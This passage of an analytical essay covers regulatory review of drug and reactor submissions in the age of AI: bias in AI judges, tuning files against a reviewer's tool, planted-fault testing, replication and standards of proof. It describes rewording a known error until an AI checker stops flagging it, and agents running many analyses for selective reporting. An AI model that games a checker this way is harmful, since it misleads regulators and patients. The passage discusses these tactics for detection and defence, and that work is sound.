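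- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own family by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a third marked its family down by 2.8%.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three families and found no preference.

Such a bias would matter most when a reviewer asks the tool whether an argument is convincing, and much less when the tool compares two numbers. A regulator can easily reduce the risk by asking which model drafted the file and reviewing it with a different one that is about as accurate. It shouldn't expect that step alone to give much protection against errors that both models make. Pairing a language model with a person or a simple program, like the one Alfaqeeh and colleagues combined with an AI, is better than pairing it with another language model.

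### Tuning a file to the reviewer's tool

FDA officials have told companies to expect AI to read their submissions, and Turow advises companies to run submissions through AI before filing. This is good advice if companies use the AI to find errors, and regulators should want them to do so. For example, if the text of a trial report gives 12 deaths and a table gives 14, the AI can flag the difference, and the company can check the patient records and correct the text.

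A company can also use the same tool to learn which errors it misses. A writer could leave the wrong number in place and reword the paragraph until the AI stops flagging it. If the tool misses 20% of such errors, and each new wording gives an independent chance of a miss, ten wordings give an 89% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The real chance is lower because some errors will stand out however they are worded, but the writer can keep trying with little effort. A reviewer can distinguish this from honest correction by comparing drafts, since an honest correction changes the number or the claim rather than only the wording.

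A regulator's AI tool is less informative when a company has already checked its file with AI, even if the company did so honestly. Say a file has 50 faults, and the company's AI finds 40, which the company corrects. If the regulator runs the same model, it may find almost none of the remaining ten, because the model has already missed them once. A different model that catches 40% of them would find four. The corrections make the file much better, but the regulator's clean result mostly repeats what the company already knew.

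This problem grows if many companies use one checker. Enveda, a drug developer, is urging others to reuse its AI tool for checking manufacturing records, according to Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026). Sharing the tool would probably remove many errors across the industry but leave the same kinds of error in everyone's records.

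Regulators can make it harder for applicants to tune their documents to an AI reviewer by publishing the criteria but keeping the exact prompts private. NRC's slides include the prompt that sorts sections into categories. An applicant could try that prompt on its own draft, with a model from the same company, and reword a section until the model puts it in the lightest category. Secrecy won't stop a determined applicant, because anyone can buy access to the models, and they tend to miss similar things. So people whom the applicant can't rehearse against have to do some of the checking.

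### Planting faults to test a review tool

The most direct way to measure a review tool is to give it files with known faults:

1. Copy some real applications that staff have already reviewed closely. Have people who don't operate the tool plant faults based on past cases, such as a placebo result credited to the drug, a wrong safety limit or an unfavourable study missing from the summary.
2. Run the tool several times with the prompts that staff normally use. Record the share of faults it misses for each type, and how many correct items it flags.
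3. Give reviewers who haven't seen the files the same number of hours, without the tool. Give another group the tool and count the time they spend checking its alarms.
4. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompts or the search settings change. A result from Elsa's Claude version says little about the Gemini version.
5. Set aside a random share of new applications for human review alone.

Results by type matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. These invented results are for 100 planted faults of each type:

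| Planted fault | Tool misses | Reviewers miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and table disagree | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| Number comes from the wrong patient group | 25 | 35 | 12 |
| Summary omits an unfavourable study | 60 | 40 | 35 |

The tool misses fewer faults than the reviewers overall (88 versus 105), but it is much worse at noticing the omitted study, and that study could change the decision. The last column shows that adding the tool to human review would help a great deal with mismatched numbers but very little with omissions.

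The number of planted faults limits how precisely the agency can estimate a tool's miss rate. If a tool misses 10 out of 50 planted faults, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. If it misses 40 out of 200, the range narrows to about 15% to 26%. Real files also contain faults that nobody knew about, so someone should investigate an unexpected alarm before counting it as false.

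Planted faults only test for problems that somebody has thought of. The human-only share partly makes up for this, because staff may find new kinds of real faults. The agency can then run the tool on those files, without showing the reviewers its results, to see whether it would have found the same faults. If applicants are tuning their files, the tool may get worse at finding real faults while its score on planted ones stays the same. Human-only review also keeps reviewers in practice at reading evidence themselves, a skill that Athni fears they could lose.

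Gorbett and colleagues offer an easier check that needs no answer key. The tester gives the tool two opposite claims separately, for example "deaths were more common on the drug than on placebo" and "deaths were no more common on the drug than on placebo". A tool that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their experiments, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the rest, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which this check can't detect, so it can supplement planted faults but can't replace them.

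### Compared with leaving the file unread

A flawed tool may still be far better than no reading. A random sample of 150 items will almost certainly miss a single critical error in a file of 10,000, but a tool that reads everything and misses 20% of such errors has an 80% chance of flagging it. If the tool wrongly flags 1% of the correct items, staff have about 100 false alarms to check, which takes 50 hours at half an hour each. At a 10% false alarm rate, checking takes 500 hours, and busy staff may start ignoring the alarms.

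Human reviewers are unlikely to catch up with the volume of submissions. Borfitz (2026) reports in *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* that a former FDA chief information officer estimates submissions doubled over 20 years and will double again in the next 20. The former officer also thinks their volume and complexity are growing faster than AI's ability to help. Refusing to use AI tools until they are perfect would be hard to justify when nobody would otherwise look at most of the pages.

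The case for AI is much weaker when it replaces reading that people now do. An agency might cut reviewers because the tool seems to do their work, then have too few people left to check its answers. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some, and Athni warns that cuts like these could leave Elsa's results unverified. AI should read the parts of a file that would otherwise go unread, while people continue to trace the claims that approval depends on.

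Dave, of Argonne National Laboratory, goes further and suggests that AI agents settle routine exchanges between nuclear license applicants and NRC. The supporting analysis of more than 1,200 documents found that 95% of exchanges raised no issue that blocked the application. On that basis, Dave projects a 15-month review costing $28 million. But an agent would have to judge whether an exchange was routine before it was resolved, and staff know this only afterward. If the agent mistook one of the other 5% for a routine matter, an engineer might never see the question. NRC could measure how often an agent makes this mistake by planting known blocking issues among past exchanges before it lets the agent settle real ones.

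## Ordering independent replication and setting the standard of proof

Reviewers can find errors in the evidence an applicant submitted, but somebody has to run a new study to learn whether it would get the same result. Replication, which tests the same claim with new data, is the strongest check on a false positive, and usually the slowest and most expensive.

### What a second trial buys

FDA's usual threshold is a one-sided significance level of 0.025, which is the favourable half of the two-sided 5% test. A useless drug passes one such trial 1 time in 40 and both of two independent trials 1 time in 1,600.

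The chance that a drug that passes its trial works also depends on the share of tested drugs that work. Suppose companies test 10,000 drugs, 10% of them work, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

| Evidence | Effective drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Chance that a drug that passed works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean trial | 900 | 225 | 80% |
| Two clean trials | 810 | 6 | 99% |
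| One trial with selective reporting | 900 | 1,800 | 33% |
| The same trial, then a clean replication | 810 | 45 | 95% |

The last two rows cover a hypothetical case in which selective reporting raises the first trial's false positive rate from 2.5% to 20%. An increase that large would be hard to produce in a blinded trial with a locked plan, but some of the AI agents that researchers have tested could easily produce it when analyzing hospital records.

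The same results are easier to work out with odds. An effective drug passes a clean trial 36 times as often as a useless one (0.9/0.025), so each pass makes the odds that the drug works 36 times as high. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 4 to 1 after one pass and reach 144 to 1 after two. A pass in the trial with selective reporting multiplies the odds by only 4.5.

Requiring two trials also means rejecting another 90 effective drugs. A company could avoid most of that loss by running one trial of twice the size and meeting a threshold of 1 in 1,600. This trial would detect an effective drug 91% of the time, compared with 81% for the pair. If luck were the only danger, the single large trial would be better. A second trial is worth more when the danger is a systematic error, such as a biased scoring tool or a hidden choice of analysis, because a larger trial only repeats that error on more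 patients.

### FDA's one-trial default

The FDA traditionally expected two positive trials. Since 1997, the law has also let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, meaning other support for the drug's effect, and single-trial approval became common long before it was official policy. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug was one. In 2024, 66% of new drugs relied on a single trial, according to an AgencyIQ figure in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

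In February, FDA commissioner Makary and Prasad, then head of the agency's biologics centre, announced that the default for approval would be one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials (*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary, 2026). They argued that two trials made sense when companies barely understood the biology of the substances they tested, but that companies can now show that a drug hits its target and changes the right markers in the body. A pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years, so dropping one would bring drugs to patients sooner and perhaps more cheaply. They added that two badly designed trials give false assurance, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more closely.

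They still reserve the right to ask for a second trial, for instance when a drug's mechanism is vague or the outcome is a surrogate, a measure that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. Yet their main success story relied on a surrogate. FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on blood counts, and death rates later fell sharply.

The argument about biology amounts to a claim that more of the drugs now entering trials work. If half of them did, a drug that passed one clean trial would have a 97% chance of working, and a second trial would add little. But a well-understood target doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. AI-discovered molecules, for instance, have done no better than other drugs in Phase 2.

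Many critics objected to how FDA made the change. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data had driven the decision and whether FDA had consulted anyone. Richard Pazdur, who long ran the agency's cancer centre, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the policy and its announcement were among the reasons he left. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, considered the approach reasonable but said a short article couldn't cover all the details. He had worked on heart trials large enough to meet the two-trial statistical standard on their own.

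Other objections concern the policy itself. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, told BioSpace that in common conditions such as diabetes, even one large trial may not show all of a drug's benefits and risks. The consultant Steven Grossman doubted that single-trial approvals would rise much, but thought the burden had shifted from companies, which used to argue that one trial was enough, to FDA, which now has to explain why it wants another. The law firm Arnold & Porter sees the same possible shift in the draft guidance that followed (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

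That draft, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), came out in June and is more careful than the article. A company relying on one trial will generally need either strong confirmatory evidence, usually from controlled trials of related drugs or diseases, or a "highly persuasive" trial. A highly persuasive trial measures something that matters to patients, such as survival, and has consistent results and little missing data. For such a trial, the early-trial information that justified running it may be enough confirmation.

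The one-trial default is in use, but the guidance isn't final. Comments closed on 22 September, and Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* still described it as a draft on 3 December. Both officials who announced the policy have left their posts. In July, Makary's successor, Kyle Diamantas, distanced the agency from some policies Makary had announced in journal articles (RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*), though he did so in an unpublished letter to a member of Congress, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026). The one-trial default has firmer backing because the draft guidance sets it out. Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner is the new acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

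Europe hasn't followed. EMA has accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but only if the trial is exceptionally compelling, with statistical evidence much stronger than the usual 5% significance level requires. Clinical Supply Leader reports that EMA's leadership argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

### Confirmatory evidence that AI makes cheap

Confirmatory evidence now partly replaces the second trial, so it matters how easily a company could produce it for a drug that does nothing. FDA's earlier guidance, from 2023, listed seven kinds. Clinical Supply Leader points out that a company can obtain four of them without giving anyone its drug: animal data, data on similar drugs, natural history (how a disease runs without treatment) and real-world evidence.

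| Confirmatory evidence | What AI makes cheap | What stays expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of the drug in a related disease | The write-up | Treating the patients |
| Trials of similar drugs | Finding the most flattering comparison | Nothing, if others have published the trials |
| Hospital records and natural history | Running hundreds of analyses | Collecting new records |
| Mechanism of action | Simulations and literature reviews | Measurements in cells or patients |
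| Animal data | Scoring slides | The animal study |

Hospital records are the biggest worry because the data already exist. Suppose a company's agent keeps searching the records for support and finds it for 90% of effective drugs and 50% of useless ones. Finding support then multiplies the odds that a drug works by only 1.8. A drug with an 80% chance of working after its trial would rise to 88%, and one at 33% would rise to 47%. A clean replication would have raised the second drug's chance to 95%.

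In the draft, FDA partly guards against this by preferring confirmation from other controlled trials and asking companies to submit conflicting evidence too. The protection is weaker for serious diseases with few treatments, where the agency may accept laboratory evidence about mechanism. A company could then use the same AI platform to choose the drug's target and to write the argument that the target matters. A reviewer should give confirmatory evidence little weight unless it could have counted against the drug and the company would have had to report it in that case.

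### A stricter threshold for long shots

FDA also states in the draft that the right significance level depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. When that prior probability is low, for example because nobody understands the disease well, a single trial at 0.025 may let through too many false positives. The agency doesn't give any numbers, but the earlier assumptions supply some:

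| Share of candidates that work | Chance a drug works after one pass at 0.025 | Threshold at which one pass gives 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 0.047 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.012 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.005 |
| 2% | 42% | 0.001 |

Lowering the significance threshold from 0.025 to 0.005 while keeping 90% power takes about 40% more patients. This costs much less than a second trial, but it protects only against false positives due to chance.

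Agreeing on the prior probability that the drug works is the difficult part. An applicant will say it was high and may cite its AI's predictions, but a model that picked the drug from thousands of candidates probably overestimates its chance of success. The past success rate of drugs at the same stage for the same disease is a better starting point. The reviewer can then adjust that rate for laboratory or patient data that played no part in choosing the drug. FDA and the company should agree on the threshold before the trial.

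The draft also allows the opposite adjustment. For a fatal disease with no good treatment, FDA may accept a threshold looser than 0.025.

### What makes a replication independent

Two studies are independent to the extent that an error in one does not make the same error more likely in the other. The number of organisations involved is a poor guide to independence, and a list of what the studies share is a better one.

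| Shared | Error that could pass both studies |
|---|---|
| Data | The patients on the drug happened to be healthier |
| Laboratory | Staff invent measurements, as at IBT |
| Funding | Both laboratories hope for more work from the applicant |
| Analysis code | The program drops patients who got worse |
| AI model | The tool mistakes a change in staining for healing |

A rerun of the applicant's pipeline shares everything with the original study except perhaps the funding. If the regulator runs the same code and model on the same data, any false positive will recur. A successful rerun was almost certain whether or not the drug works, so it does not change the odds that it does. Such a rerun, called reproduction, is worth doing because it exposes wrong numbers, missing files and undisclosed manual steps, but it can't count as a second study.

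Replacing only the data guards against luck but not against the other errors. Say 1 trial design in 20 has a flaw that makes any drug appear to work. If a company uses the same design for both trials, a useless drug will pass both about 5% of the time, 80 times the 1 in 1,600 expected from luck alone. If the second trial has a different design, with its own 1-in-20 chance of a flaw, the figure falls to about 0.5%. If 10% of candidates are effective, a drug that passes both trials has a 64% chance of working when the trials share a design and a 94% chance when the designs differ.

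FDA similarly notes in the draft that an unrecognised flaw is less likely to affect two trials that aren't identical. Its example is a diabetes drug that one trial tests in patients on diet and exercise alone and another in patients already taking other drugs. Success in both supports a broader claim, but if only one succeeds, it is hard to know whether the first result was wrong or the drug helps only some patients. A replication meant to check a doubtful result should keep the same dose, type of patient and outcome, but change the people, laboratory, code and AI model. The new team should also lock its plan first and write its own program without seeing the applicant's.

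A failed replication counts heavily but isn't conclusive, because a trial with 90% power misses one effective drug in ten. If a drug has an 80% chance of working after one clean pass, a clean failure in the next trial lowers that chance to 29%. The regulator must decide beforehand how it will treat a split result. If it approves whenever at least one of two trials succeeds, a useless drug has a 4.9% chance of approval, which is higher than with one trial. FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without.

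### When it pays to submit a useless product

So far, the share of candidates that work has been fixed. In practice it depends on the standard of proof, because companies decide what to submit. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, analyse this as a bet. If producing the evidence costs C, a useless product has a chance p of passing, and approval brings a profit of R, submitting the product pays on average when

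p × R > C.

In their example, a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that submits a drug it knows to be useless loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion and the statistical test stays the same, the company gains $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one and 80% power, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless.

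Dividing C by p gives the profit above which a useless product is worth submitting. These figures assume that a trial costs $50 million:

| Evidence | Average cost | Chance that a useless product passes | Submitting it pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, stopping if the first fails | $51 million | 1 in 1,600 | $82 billion |
| One trial | $50 million | 1 in 40 | $2 billion |
| One trial with selective reporting | $50 million | 1 in 5 | $250 million |
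| Computed evidence with selective reporting | $1 million | 1 in 5 | $5 million |

Requiring two trials deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs, while requiring only one leaves it tempting for any big seller. The last row is the most relevant to AI. The cost of evidence has always discouraged companies from seeking approval for poor products, though nobody designed it to. If AI makes evidence 50 times cheaper, this deterrent becomes 50 times weaker unless p also falls. AI can also raise p by making selective reporting easier.

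Cheaper trials would let companies test effective drugs for diseases with few patients, which may never repay a $50 million trial. The regulator should welcome the saving but tighten the test, keeping the chance that a useless product passes (p) below the cost of the evidence divided by the value of the product (C/R). If evidence for a product worth $2 billion costs $5 million, p should be under 1 in 400. Replication helps meet this standard because it lowers p and raises C.

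Companies are less cynical than the model implies. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that companies seldom know whether a drug works, and that lawsuits, reluctant insurers and damaged reputations also deter bluffing. In a similar analysis by Tetenov, even a 15% false positive rate would deter bluffing for an average drug. But a company can submit a long shot without knowing that the drug is useless. Drug companies have a huge stock of abandoned candidates, and AI can generate more. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) finds that the share of false positives among approvals depends on companies' incentives and on what they privately believe about their products.

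### Who could pay for a replication and run it

The applicant should normally pay, because it stands to profit, but it shouldn't choose who does the work. A regulator could collect the money and commission a laboratory or trial network that doesn't depend on the applicant for business. The practical options differ a good deal between fields:

| | Medicine | Chemicals | Reactors and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
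| Full replication | A second trial, at $30 million to $150 million | A repeat of the test, up to $2 million to $5 million for a rodent cancer study | A new experiment on a test rig |
| Cheaper partial check | Blind rereading of scans or biopsies | A cell or Ames test of a predicted result | A separate team's calculation with a different code |
| Who could run it | University hospitals or a public research agency | A laboratory the regulator picks | A national laboratory or the regulator's engineers |
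| Who could pay | The applicant or a public fund | All the companies that registered the substance | The developer, through review fees |

Chemicals are the easiest place to start. Many tests are quick, companies that share a registration could split the bill, and the laboratory needn't know whose substance it is testing. Medicine is harder because of the cost and because patients have to volunteer. Public money may also be scarce. Kaplan found that the US National Institutes of Health supported a shrinking share of the studies behind new drugs.

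Partial checks often give the best value. If the doubt is about an AI tool that scored the trial's biopsies, specialists can reread a random sample for a small fraction of the price of a new trial. Because the biopsies come from the same patients, agreement wouldn't rule out a chance result in the trial, but it would address the doubt about the scoring. In engineering, a new rig test is stronger evidence than a second simulation, which may share the first one's experimental data and assumptions.

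If a regulator replicates only a random sample of approvals, the threat alone would deter few companies. If a useless product has a 1 in 5 chance of passing, costs $50 million in evidence and would bring $1 billion in profit once approved, submitting it gains the company $150 million on average. Replicating 10% of approvals, and canceling the profit when the replication fails, reduces that gain only to about $130 million. Removing the remaining gain would take a fine of nearly $7 billion. Random replication is still useful for measuring how often approvals are wrong, but for deterrence the regulator should always replicate when a valuable approval rests on one cheap source of evidence.

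### What waiting costs patients

Delaying approval can kill people if the drug works. Suppose an effective drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year from a disease with no other treatment, while a useless one would cause 50 deaths a year through side effects. A second trial takes two years. If the drug has an 80% chance of working, waiting for the results would cause 1,600 deaths on average and prevent 20. If the chance is 33%, waiting would cause about 670 deaths and prevent 67. In both cases, approving the drug while the second trial runs is clearly better.

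That is the strongest argument for FDA's flexibility, and many patients tell the agency they would accept less certainty for earlier access. Bates and colleagues cite an analysis by Isakov and colleagues that weighed such harms and recommended thresholds between 1% and 30%, depending on the type of drug. But Bates and colleagues object that the analysis leaves out how companies would respond. If a lower standard attracted so many weak candidates that only 1% worked, a drug that passed the trial with selective reporting would have about a 4% chance of working. Waiting would then lead to 87 deaths and prevent 96. So a standard that is right for one promising drug can be wrong as a general policy.

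The case for requiring independent replication before approval is also stronger when patients have other options. A useless drug for a treatable infection can keep people from taking one that works, and a new pill for mild eczema can wait two years without much harm.

Sometimes nobody can run a replication. If 300 people in the world have a disease and 200 joined the first trial, too few remain for a second. FDA notes in the draft that a second trial may be unethical after a well-run one has shown a large drop in deaths, because half the new patients would have to go without the drug. Engineers can't stage a full reactor accident. In these cases, the regulator has to require stronger support from the evidence it can get, such as an effect too large for plausible bias to explain, a separate laboratory's measurements of stored samples, or natural history data that the company didn't also use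 as the trial's control group.

### What studies after approval can replace

Some questions are better answered after approval. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 2% chance of appearing among the 234 treated patients in the earlier trial example. A trial would need about 30,000 treated patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and few companies could enrol that many. Studies of patients who take the drug in ordinary care can detect such a rare effect, provided somebody counts the cases consistently and compares these patients with similar ones who don't take the drug.

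Replacing the second trial of effectiveness is much harder. Prasad and Makary paired the one-trial default with a plan to collect better data on products after they go on sale, and Clinical Supply Leader argues that studies FDA requires after approval now provide evidence that a second trial once did. Hospital records can't fully replace that trial, because doctors choose who gets the drug and an AI agent can choose among analyses. A randomised trial can, but few patients will accept a placebo once they can get the drug from a pharmacy. The company also gains from every delay. If a useless drug earns $500 million a year, finishing the study a year late earns the company more than the study costs.

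A regulator can deal with both problems by requiring the company to enrol all the patients for the second trial before approval, and by letting the approval lapse if the results don't arrive on time. Withdrawing a drug that patients believe in is still painful, so the company and the regulator should agree in advance on the result that would trigger a withdrawal.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, work out how approval in stages could still deter bluffing. They measure evidence on a scale where a useless drug's chance of ever reaching level a is at most 1/a, however often the company looks at the data. If reaching each level aⱼ brings an extra profit of rⱼ, a useless drug can't pay on average as long as

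r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C.

With a $50 million trial, a company could earn $250 million from a small group of patients at level 10 and another $2.5 billion from the full market at level 100. Each stage is worth at most $25 million on average to a company with a useless drug, so together they at most cover the trial's cost. The FDA doesn't control drug profits, so it could only approximate these payoffs by limiting which patients may receive the drug at first. The guarantee fails if the company can hide bad results, because the 1/a limit holds only when all the data are counted.

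For chemicals, monitoring after approval is a poor substitute for testing beforehand. Cancers can take decades to appear, and nobody can recall a substance that has already reached rivers. Emissions tests on cars already in use are quicker, and researchers used them to expose Volkswagen's cheating. A reactor operator can raise the power in steps and compare measured and predicted temperatures at each step. This tests the simulation of normal operation but not the accident calculations.
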